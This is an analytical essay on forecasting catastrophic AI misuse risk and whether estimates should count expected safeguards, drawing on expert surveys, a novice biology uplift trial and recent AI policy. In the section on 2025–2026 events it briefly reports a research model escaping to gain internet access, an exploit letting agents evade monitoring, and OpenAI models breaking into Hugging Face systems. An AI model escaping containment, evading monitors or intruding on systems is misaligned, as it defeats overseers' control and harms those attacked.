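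The 21% estimate also needs careful reading. FRI's annual risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years, a fourteenth as much. Much of that gap must come from what the two studies count. FRI counts epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, whereas a Delphi catastrophe can be purely financial. If cybercrime already causes $500 billion of damage a year, as one estimate mentioned earlier suggests, AI would only need to account for a fifth of one year's total to pass $100 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that pilot testers found an earlier threshold of $10 billion too low for this kind of reason. The category is also broad, ranging from governments' autonomous weapons programmes to individuals with ordinary chatbots. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, while FRI reports medians.

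Neither scenario gives an unconditional forecast, because the experts didn't say how likely the pragmatic mitigations were. If the chance is 50% and business as usual is the only alternative, the unconditional forecast for weapons and cyberattacks is 16.5%. If the chance is 20%, the forecast is 19.2%. Both calculations leave out the possibility that governments and companies weaken their current controls, which could push the forecast above 21%. Saeri and colleagues avoid this problem by using the lower figure. They argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and that weapons and cyberattacks exceed that even with mitigation. This argument works regardless of how likely the mitigations are, but it relies heavily on the experts' percentages being roughly right.

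### Uplift with the filters off

Both surveys relied on experts to imagine how much AI helps an attacker. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tried to measure part of that help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet.

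The participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but no protocols or help from staff, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to ask for. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes and that isn't known to cause disease.

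Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results in the trial favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group did better at 21 of them. After seeing the data, they fitted a model that pools all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI was least useful for assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences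 and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models in the trial ran without their safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Participants also did not have to get an order past a DNA company's checks, hide equipment from a landlord or worry about the police. The result is therefore closer to a measurement of unmitigated uplift than anything in the surveys, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

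The trial still does not fully measure unmitigated risk. It covers only one factor in the chain from attempts to catastrophe, the share of people who could make a virus under good conditions. It did not measure how many people would try, and it did not test trained biologists, who might get more out of the same models. The models may also have kept their trained refusals, although these probably mattered little, because the virus was harmless and the participants had no reason to ask for anything alarming.

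If AI gave novices little help with the filters off, the filters can't have prevented much harm by novices at the time. The same filters could prevent a great deal of harm on a more capable model. A residual risk close to the unmitigated risk can therefore mean either that the controls are poor or that there isn't yet much for them to stop, which call for very different decisions. AI models have improved considerably since the summer of 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what filters prevent now.

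### Forecasts before and after the trial

FRI's second survey, of 77 people, focused on this trial. Before the results came out, the median respondent predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to double the success rate.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents learned the results and re-estimated the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues report that 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

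This is a small revision for people who had been so wrong about the trial, and it is tiny compared with their disagreement with one another. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold range. One reason for the small change is that FRI's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidents, such as a virus escaping from a research laboratory. Evidence about novices with chatbots shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk of accidents. An AI company's safeguards could do little about accidents either, so part of the 0.2% would remain however good the safeguards were.

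The respondents also estimated the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave a different result. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The 1.3% is close to the 1.25% that the first panel gave for a world where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza.

A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore corresponds to slightly more than double the risk. The risk rises less partly because it includes accidents and attacks by skilled groups, which novices' success rates don't affect. Expected mitigation may be another reason. A repeat of the trial would presumably switch off the filters again, but a real attacker in 2028 would face whatever controls existed by then. A respondent who expected strong controls would raise the outbreak risk by less. Parry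 and colleagues don't report how much each factor contributed, so the 0.7% can't be used as an estimate of the risk without safeguards.

Few of the respondents expected such results soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. On those forecasts AI adds little to the danger, so assuming better AI safeguards could hardly lower the total risk, which is only 0.2%. In the first panel's scenario with highly capable AI, a package of controls lowered the estimated risk by 0.85 percentage points, more than four times that total. How far an estimate moves when mitigation is assumed depends first on how capable the forecaster thinks AI will be, and forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated this. They expected AI to match the virologists on paper only after 2030, but it did so in 2025, and they expected it to help novices in the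 laboratory that summer far more than it did.

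## The case for counting expected mitigation

Experts give much lower estimates when they assume better controls, so anyone who has to publish a single figure must decide whether it should include the controls that governments and companies will probably adopt. The case for including them has three premises: forecasters must use all the evidence, people usually respond to visible danger, and estimates for other catastrophes already include defences.

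### Using all the evidence

A forecaster who expects new controls has to account for them when estimating the probability of a catastrophe. In the earlier invented example, the forecaster's estimate was 1.2% with today's controls and 0.72% once expected new controls were counted. If that forecaster bought $100 million of insurance against the catastrophe at a price based on the 1.2%, it would cost $1.2 million a year but be worth only $720,000 by the forecaster's own estimate.

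A forecaster who leaves out what legislatures and companies will do, because it is hard to predict, is still making a guess about it. Holding today's controls fixed for ten years means assuming a 100% chance that no company will add or drop a safeguard and no country will change its laws, which hardly anyone believes.

The fixed figure isn't always the cautious one, either. If the same forecaster saw a 30% chance that AI-specific controls would disappear, a 60% chance that they would stay the same and a 10% chance that they would get stronger, the forecast would be 1.36%, above the current-controls risk.

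The premise applies only to forecasts of what will happen. A legislator who wants to know what would happen if a bill failed needs a conditional estimate instead. For an unconditional forecast, the premise is close to true by definition, but a forecaster can't use it to determine how much of a response to expect.

### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters may underestimate mitigation. The philosopher Stefan Schubert, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), argues that people who predict disasters too often assume that others will sleepwalk into them. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental disasters, shortages of natural resources, and mass computer failures on 1 January 2000, because older programs stored years as two digits. Schubert thinks most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe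 if people hadn't worked hard to prevent it.

Schubert suggests two reasons why estimates of risk may neglect mitigation. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. People also don't always distinguish predictions from warnings. A pure prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless someone takes appropriate action. "AI will help terrorists cause an epidemic" could be either, and anyone who takes a warning like this as a prediction will overestimate the risk.

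Readers replied to Schubert with examples of disasters that people failed to prevent. The crisis that led to the First World War lasted more than a month, and diplomats still didn't settle it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders could take reckless risks because they believed central banks had learned how to prevent recessions. Schubert answered that his claim was about averages, and that it wasn't clear whether people had just sleepwalked into these disasters or whether observers had wrongly expected someone to act. Only the second kind of case would show a bias in the opposite direction. The 1914 and 2008 examples do seem to be of that kind, since both describe people who relied on somebody else to handle the problem.

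Nobody has settled the question by counting past predictions. One reader pointed out that a fair test would need a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which would be hard to collect. Another asked how many of the famous predicted disasters were ever going to happen.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has published estimates of many existential risks, distinguishes between reducing a risk and learning that it was always lower than it looked. Action on climate change reduced the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Scientists have also found evidence that temperatures will respond less to emissions than they had feared, but this changed only the estimate of the risk. A disaster that fails to arrive supports Schubert's argument only if people's actions prevented it. It is hard to say how many computer systems would have failed in 2000 without the repairs.

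Sleepwalk bias is therefore a plausible reason to lower a pessimistic forecast somewhat, but nobody knows by how much. Schubert treats it as one consideration that others may outweigh, and accepts that people who study existential risk may have already corrected for it or even overcorrected.

### When societies fail to act

After the replies, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast for anyone to react. People may be unable to tell whether it is coming, or voters may not care enough for it to displace more immediate concerns. Conflict or free-riding may prevent cooperation, and the problem may be technically harder than it first seemed. Schubert suspects that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and those that don't.

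AI misuse meets some of these conditions, though cyberattacks and biological attacks differ considerably in how early the danger would become visible. Criminals attack computer networks every day, so a new AI capability should show up in many small attacks before a catastrophic one. Biological attacks would give less warning, because the first successful AI-enabled attack could cause an epidemic.

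*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center, observes that AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now treat an AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. The size of the danger is much harder to judge, because the written virology test and the laboratory trial gave conflicting evidence.

Voters care about AI, though not necessarily about misuse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That poll would count someone who objects to a nearby data centre the same as someone who fears bioterrorism.

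Free-riding is a more serious difficulty. A company that gives away a powerful model gains users while the whole world shares the risk, and a country that restrains its own companies can still suffer attacks that use foreign models. The technical problem is also hard. According to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times, the research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard can prevent someone from trying to develop weapons with AI, and recommends several layers, including restricted access, screening of materials and detection of misuse.

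By these criteria, a society is more likely to act in time to prevent catastrophic cybercrime, which gives repeated warnings, than to prevent a first biological attack. It is least likely to act in time where safety depends on every capable developer being careful.

### Whether a response would be enough

Matthew Barnett made a similar criticism in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), arguing that many stories of AI catastrophe rely on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity" that ignores the danger or does little about it. In one such story, by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets such incidents as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert had replied that people would react much more strongly, because the harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was becoming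 more powerful every year.

Barnett's evidence of attention to AI risk was President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety, a congressional hearing and a statement by leading scientists about the risk of extinction. These came while AI still had little economic effect, so Barnett expected the rules to get stricter as the systems improved. Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models.

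One reply to *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* objected that these policies came about through the hard work of people worried about AI. Another pointed out that China and the European Union had started regulating AI without much influence from those people. The dispute matters more for assigning credit than for forecasting. Barnett saw little value in predicting a world without the campaigners, since they would almost certainly intervene, though a forecast that persuaded them to stop would undermine itself.

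President Trump revoked Biden's order, Barnett's main evidence, in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Barnett was more worried about bad regulation than about none, and cited a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when the copying itself was lawful. A reader feared that governments would pass mostly sensible rules but leave a huge gap for open-source models.

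Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks society's attentiveness matters much less. In 2023 Bensinger argued that the case for expecting ruin from AI rests mostly on the technical difficulty of making a powerful system pursue the right goals and of stopping other people from deploying dangerous ones. The case requires only weak claims about society, for example that if fifty large companies could use a dangerous system, at least one would. Bensinger doesn't claim to know whether people will panic and ban things, but thinks that even if a ban delayed superintelligent AI by five or even twenty years, which it might, the AI would probably still cause a catastrophe when it arrived.

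Schubert objected that nine of Bensinger's ten published reasons concerned AI systems and only one concerned society's response. If the outcome depends on an uncertain response, the outcome should be uncertain too. Bensinger acknowledged a tension and called this uncertainty one of the largest reasons for hope. But he thought an adequate response would have to be so much better than anything governments have managed before that one can be fairly confident it won't happen.

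Barnett and Bensinger disagree less than they appear to, because Barnett predicts that governments will act, while Bensinger doubts that acting would be enough. Someone who counts expected mitigation needs to estimate both how likely governments are to act and how likely their actions are to be enough. Bensinger's argument is also weaker for misuse than for misalignment, because some of the useful measures against misuse are ordinary. For example, governments could require DNA manufacturers to check their customers without doing anything unprecedented.

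Misuse does have a close parallel to the fifty companies in the release of model weights. If each of 20 capable developers independently had a 5% chance of publishing the weights of a dangerous model, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would do so.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

AI companies have responded to dangers they could see. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

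This is good evidence that a leading company will interrupt valuable work, but the company was responding to a model's escape rather than to human misuse. Outsiders also haven't been able to confirm all of the repairs. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, and they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes.

Other measures address misuse more directly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times, the government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million.

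Voluntary promises have been less dependable. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force.

American states have passed AI laws, but the country still had no comprehensive federal law in December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). California has SB 53, New York has the RAISE Act, and Connecticut now has a broad AI law, which the governor signed although the CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked for a veto. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the group's count of 131 state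 AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. That count covers AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence of action on catastrophic misuse.

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI, with mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

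Colorado weakened its own AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version based on notices before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

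The midterm elections of November 2026 should have changed many forecasts, even though they changed nothing about viruses or AI models. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest models, would originally have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but its Democratic co-author now wants it to leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats couldn't override a presidential veto alone, however, because that takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

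People do respond to AI risk, as Barnett expected, but their responses have often been short-lived. Many of the laws and bills require companies to publish plans or report incidents, which may lead to better safeguards but doesn't directly stop an attacker. A forecaster should consider both how likely people are to adopt a control and how likely it is to last.

### Open weights and access controls

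Customer checks and monitoring protect only models that a company keeps on its own servers. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" when other organisations hold the weights.

The benefit of restricting a closed model therefore depends on how soon an open one catches up. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Using an index of general capability that combines many tests, the research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For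 cyber skills alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks underestimate it by almost a factor of two, although some of the private tests behind that finding ran open models through outside providers, which may have hurt their performance. A joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also found that Kimi K3, which its developer planned to release openly, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Even so, doubling Epoch AI's figure of four months gives only eight. None of these figures measures biological skill separately.

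A lag of a few months between closed and open models matters a lot in a one-year forecast but hardly at all in a ten-year one. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, and the annual risk is 1.0% if anyone can use it and 0.4% while access controls work. If an open model matches it after six months, the risk in the first year is 0.7%. Over ten years the annual risks add up to 9.7%, compared with 10% with no access controls and 4% if the controls worked throughout. A forecaster who assumed the controls would work for the whole decade would understate the risk by more than half.

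The delay gives defenders extra months to repair software or prepare other protections. Governments could also restrict the release of weights, but American law has limited power over what the Chinese developers of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 publish. A long forecast should attribute more of the expected mitigation to DNA screening and policing than to access controls, because screening and policing don't depend on which model an attacker uses.

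### Comparison with nuclear war and pandemics

People often want an estimate of AI risk so they can compare it with other dangers. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war ordinarily account for deterrence and hotlines between governments, and estimates for pandemics account for hospitals and vaccines. An AI estimate that leaves out controls makes AI look worse by comparison than it should. If the annual risk of nuclear war were 1.0%, the unmitigated 2.0% in the invented example would make AI misuse seem twice as likely as nuclear war, while the forecast of 0.72% would make it seem less likely.

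Ord's estimates of existential risks allow for humanity's likely response to each danger. Ord thought that business-as-usual figures would mislead by overstating the chance of a catastrophe. He compares the overall risk this century to Russian roulette with one bullet in the gun, and says there would be two without the expected response.

But existing defences support only part of this argument. If the nuclear estimate assumes today's deterrence, the comparable AI figure is the 1.2% risk under current controls, which is still above 1.0%. The 0.72% figure counts future controls on AI, so using it requires a nuclear estimate that also allows for future changes, including treaties that may expire. Allowing for such changes might make little difference to the nuclear estimate, since deterrence tends to change slowly, but it can make a large difference to the AI estimate. The fair comparison is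 between unconditional forecasts for the same period.

Even when estimates treat controls consistently, the evidence is better for some risks than for others. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that we have relevant evidence and fairly well-established models for asteroid impacts, whereas for some other risks it may be right to remain unsure of even the order of magnitude.

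### Weighting mitigation by its probability

If the premises hold, an expected control should lower a forecast in proportion to the chance that it will be in force and the chance that it will work. For a single new control, the calculation is:

forecast = current-controls risk × (1 − P(in force) × P(works if in force) × reduction if it works)

Suppose the risk under current controls is 1.2% a year. A proposed screening law has a 40% chance of being in force that year and, if it is, a 70% chance of working, in which case it would cut the risk by 60%. The forecast is then about 1.0%. Someone who assumed the law would be in force and work would forecast 0.48%.

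With several controls, the forecaster also has to consider whether they will succeed or fail together. If two laws would each halve the risk and each has a 50% chance of passing, the 1.2% falls to about 0.68% when their chances are independent, but only to 0.75% when a single election decides both.

Governments may also be more likely to act when the danger is greater, in which case expected mitigation reduces the risk by more than the average chance of action suggests. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out very useful to attackers, with an annual risk of 2.0%, or barely useful, with a risk of 0.2%. If a law that would halve the risk has a 50% chance of passing in either case, the forecast annual risk is 0.83%. If the law has an 80% chance in the dangerous case and a 20% chance in the other, the forecast falls to 0.69%. Barnett expects regulators to make this sort of adjustment, but it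 works only if the danger becomes visible before the catastrophe.

All of these probabilities come from judgement, and a forecaster who is too hopeful about politics can make almost any risk look tolerable.

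## The case for leaving expected mitigation out

Even a forecaster who predicted politics perfectly would have reasons to publish an estimate that leaves out expected mitigation. A low forecast can hide the danger that makes people work on controls, and legislators deciding on a law have little use for a prediction of their own vote. Real forecasters make mistakes about politics, which is also a reason to give a control no credit until somebody has tested it.

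### Warnings that look like forecasts

In the invented example with three possible worlds, the unconditional forecast was 0.72% a year. A finance minister who saw only that figure might decide the danger was modest and cut the budget of the agency that enforces the controls. But the forecast is well below the 2.0% risk without AI-specific controls only because the forecaster expects people to do the work which that budget funds.

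Readers can interpret a low risk estimate correctly when they know what keeps the risk low. Few airline passengers die in crashes, but people don't conclude that pilots need less training. With AI misuse, most readers don't know which controls exist or how much they reduce the risk, and a government would want to know both before relaxing any of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a policy on catastrophic risk introduced in December 2023, distinguished a model's risk before mitigation from its risk afterwards. OpenAI intended the level before mitigation to guide how much security a model needed and to drive the development of safeguards. Testers were to examine both the ordinary model and versions with extra training for the particular misuse, so that they saw the worst known case.

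When someone publishes a warning as though it were a forecast, readers take the figure for what Schubert calls a pure prediction, and the people who give warnings can lose credibility as a result. Suppose scientists issue ten warnings over a decade, each of a disaster with a 50% chance of happening if nobody acts. People act every time, and only one of the disasters happens. Anyone who took the warnings for forecasts would have expected five, and may decide that scientists exaggerate fivefold and may ignore the next warning. The scientists could have been right in all ten cases, but they can't prove it, because nobody saw what would have happened without the response. For the same reason, it is hard to show that a campaigner has picked an unreasonably frightening assumption.

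Stating the assumption removes most of the problem. "The annual risk would be 2.0% if companies dropped their AI-specific controls" is both a warning and an honest report of what the forecaster believes. A newspaper may still omit the condition when shortening the sentence. Publishing the 0.72% forecast alongside the warning helps, because seeing both figures prompts readers to ask why they differ. The warning argument therefore supports publishing both figures rather than only the higher one.

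### Whether people can predict their own decisions

A legislature deciding whether to make DNA manufacturers screen their orders might ask a forecaster how large the risk is. An unconditional forecast would include a guess about how the legislature will vote. That seems an odd thing to tell the people who are about to vote, and philosophers have a thesis that would explain why.

According to the thesis that "deliberation crowds out prediction", someone deciding what to do can't rationally assign probabilities to their options. A waiter may think there is a 60% chance that a diner will order red wine, but on this view the diner can't rationally think so while choosing between red and white.

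Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* quotes Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 argument for the thesis. Spohn held that a decision depends only on what each act would lead to and how much the decider likes those results, and wrote that "at no place does there enter any subjective probability for an act." Wlodek Rabinowicz explains in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) that Spohn also argued from betting. People's willingness to bet on an event normally shows how likely they think it is. But when they bet on their own acts, their willingness depends on what they would gain and how much they like the act anyway, so it shows nothing about how likely they think they are to do it.

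Isaac Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), a reply to Rabinowicz, gives a longer version of the betting argument. Suppose the director of an AI laboratory can either restrict a new model or release it to everyone, and prefers to restrict it. Someone offers the director a bet that pays $100 if the laboratory restricts the model. The director controls the outcome, so buying the bet for less than $100 guarantees a profit, and its fair price is $100. If the fair price of a bet measures belief, the director must be certain of restricting the model. The director then no longer regards release as possible, which leaves only one option. Principles of rational choice are supposed to rule out bad options, and here they would have nothing to rule out. Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and avoids it by denying that people should assign probabilities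 to their own options while deciding between them.

Levi's position is milder than the slogan. He claims that deciders' probabilities for their own options would be "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in the decision, but not that having them is incoherent. He also accepts that people can predict their own conduct when they aren't deciding about it.

Hájek rejects the thesis that people can't assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still deciding. He argues that they are uncertain about what they will do, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty we have. They also have plenty of evidence, such as their past choices and a slight leaning that nobody else can detect, so it would be strange if onlookers could assign a probability and they couldn't. For example, someone torn between two job offers may reasonably become more confident of accepting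 one when that employer adds $10,000 to the salary, even though they haven't decided yet.

Hájek answers Levi's argument by denying that the price of a bet always measures belief. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying. He also points out that rational people needn't be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if the director were certain of choosing rationally, it might take weeks to work out which option was rational, and until then both would remain possible.

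These replies seem to show that predicting one's own decision isn't irrational. But the case against giving legislators a prediction of their own vote requires only Spohn's narrower claim that the prediction doesn't help them choose.

Hájek disputes the narrower claim too, with less success. He notes that some decision theories do use probabilities for acts. In Richard Jeffrey's, the decider finds the chance of a result given an act by dividing one probability by another:

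P(result given act) = P(result and act) ÷ P(act)

This formula uses the probability of the act only to calculate the conditional probability on the left, and Hájek himself would prefer to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Levi likewise says that people can evaluate their options by the probability of each consequence given each option. For the screening law, those probabilities are the risk if the law passes and the risk if it fails.

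Hájek's better examples come from game theory, where some standard solutions include players' probabilities for their own acts. Such probabilities could also matter to an AI company whose rivals are trying to predict what it will do. They matter much less to a legislature deciding about DNA screening, because a virus's behavior doesn't depend on how anyone expects the legislature to vote.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Katia Vavova takes a middle position, using an example from Berislav Marušić. Someone who has kept about 30% of past exercise resolutions is thinking about running a marathon. Someone else is sure to train but can run only if they win a place in a lottery, which also has a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to think about the resolution as if it were a lottery, because keeping it is up to the runner. Thinking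 about it that way could even cause the runner to fail.

Vavova doesn't conclude that the first runner should ignore the record. Long-time smokers who know how hard quitting is will arrange support and avoid trying to quit in a stressful month. AI companies could use their own records similarly. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, which gives outsiders a reason to discount the next voluntary promise by any company. The removal also gives a company making such a promise a reason to make it harder to break, for example by giving an outside auditor a veto.

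### Deciders and bystanders

The choice argument therefore applies only to the people making a decision, and only to that decision. A legislature considering a law needs one estimate for passing it and another for rejecting it. A laboratory deciding how to release a model needs an estimate for each way of releasing it. An insurer, or a hospital manager working out how much protective equipment to store, has no say in either decision and has to predict both. Leaving out expected mitigation would give them a worse forecast.

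Nearly everyone who decides on one safeguard has no say over the others. Estimates for a legislature should therefore still include what companies are likely to do, and those for a company should include what legislatures and rival companies are likely to do.

Suppose the annual risk is 1.2% if nothing changes, 0.9% if companies tighten access to their models, 0.6% if the legislature passes a screening law, and 0.4% if both happen. Companies have a 50% chance of tightening access whatever the legislature does.

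| Invented figures | Companies don't tighten access | Companies tighten access | Average, at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening law | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.05% |
| Screening law | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The legislators should compare the 1.05% risk without the law to the 0.5% risk with it. Both figures count the mitigation expected from companies, but neither includes a guess about whether the legislature will pass the law. An insurer who gives the law a 70% chance of passing would forecast about 0.67%, which is the right figure for setting a premium. That forecast doesn't help the legislators decide, because the 70% is a guess about what they themselves will do.

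Companies' behaviour may also depend on the law. If the law made them complacent and reduced their chance of tightening access from 50% to 20%, the figure with the law would be 0.56% instead of 0.5%. The forecaster has to include such reactions, even though they are harder to predict than the laws themselves.

Hájek considers the thesis especially implausible for groups, which also deliberate and hold beliefs. A legislature does differ from a diner choosing wine, because each member controls one vote and can only predict the others. A senator deciding whether to spend a year on the screening bill needs to know its chance of passing. But when the senator votes, the useful comparison is again between 1.05% and 0.5%, because the vote makes a difference only if it decides the result.

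The argument also doesn't let deciders assume that their decisions will be carried out and last. Levi's version requires the decider to believe that whatever option is chosen will be carried out. A legislature that passes a law can't ensure that companies will obey it or that a later legislature will keep it. Colorado replaced its AI Act within about two years of passing it. An estimate of what a law will achieve over ten years should therefore count the chance of weak enforcement or repeal, even when its readers are the ones voting for the law.

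The choice argument shows that a single unconditional forecast is the wrong thing to give people deciding how to respond to the risk. But a published estimate will usually reach bystanders too, and the argument gives no reason to withhold the forecast from them.

### Credit for untested controls

A company that wants a low risk estimate can easily get one by counting promised safeguards, without running the thousands of trials it can take to test one. For this reason, Srivastava gives no credit to controls that nobody has tested.

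Controls that work well on their own may still fail together. Suppose a company has three safeguards and each stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that thieves copy the model's weights, and that every attacker then uses the stolen copy and avoids all the safeguards. The expected share of attacks that get through rises to about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal this risk.

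It can also be unclear whether a promised safeguard exists. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "high" level of cyber risk. In February, safety experts claimed that OpenAI hadn't added safeguards against misalignment that its policy required. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one hadn't shown it could. That July, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reportedly after operating on their own for days.

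The wording of the policy does little to settle the dispute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use among the safeguards for models with "high" cyber capability. The list doesn't mention independence, although the description of the risk in the neighbouring column does. A similar dispute could have arisen over a safeguard against misuse. An outsider who read the policy and counted the safeguard in a risk estimate would have included a control that the company didn't think it had to provide.

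Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the most direct criticism of companies on this point in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as the authors' own view. They reviewed the early 2025 safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the five policies provided for estimating any probability, before or after mitigation, and none named a level of residual risk that the company would accept.

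Collman and colleagues think a policy should at least point to a process that produces the numbers, even if it doesn't contain them. They want companies to estimate the total risk they are creating, the reliability of their safeguards and the chance that a test misses a dangerous capability, and to explain how they arrived at each figure. They say NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure along with the thresholds at which it would stop. They expect people to attack any numbers AI companies publish, and regard that as "to some extent, the whole point", since outsiders can't criticise an estimate that nobody has written down.

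Collman and colleagues suspect that commercial pressure explains the missing estimates, because an honest estimate might put off investors and make governments ask whether these companies should exist. This is plausible, but they infer it from the companies' incentives and have no inside evidence. They also believe that the most likely result of building superintelligent AI is disaster, though their complaint doesn't depend on that belief.

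Their review is somewhat dated, because it covered OpenAI's 2023 policy and Anthropic has since rewritten its own, but some of their reasons for distrusting safeguards still apply. They say protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or even minutes of a model's release. They also warn against measuring a defence by how much of a system it covers. If determined attackers search for the 1% that a company left unprotected, covering the other 99% may stop very few of them.

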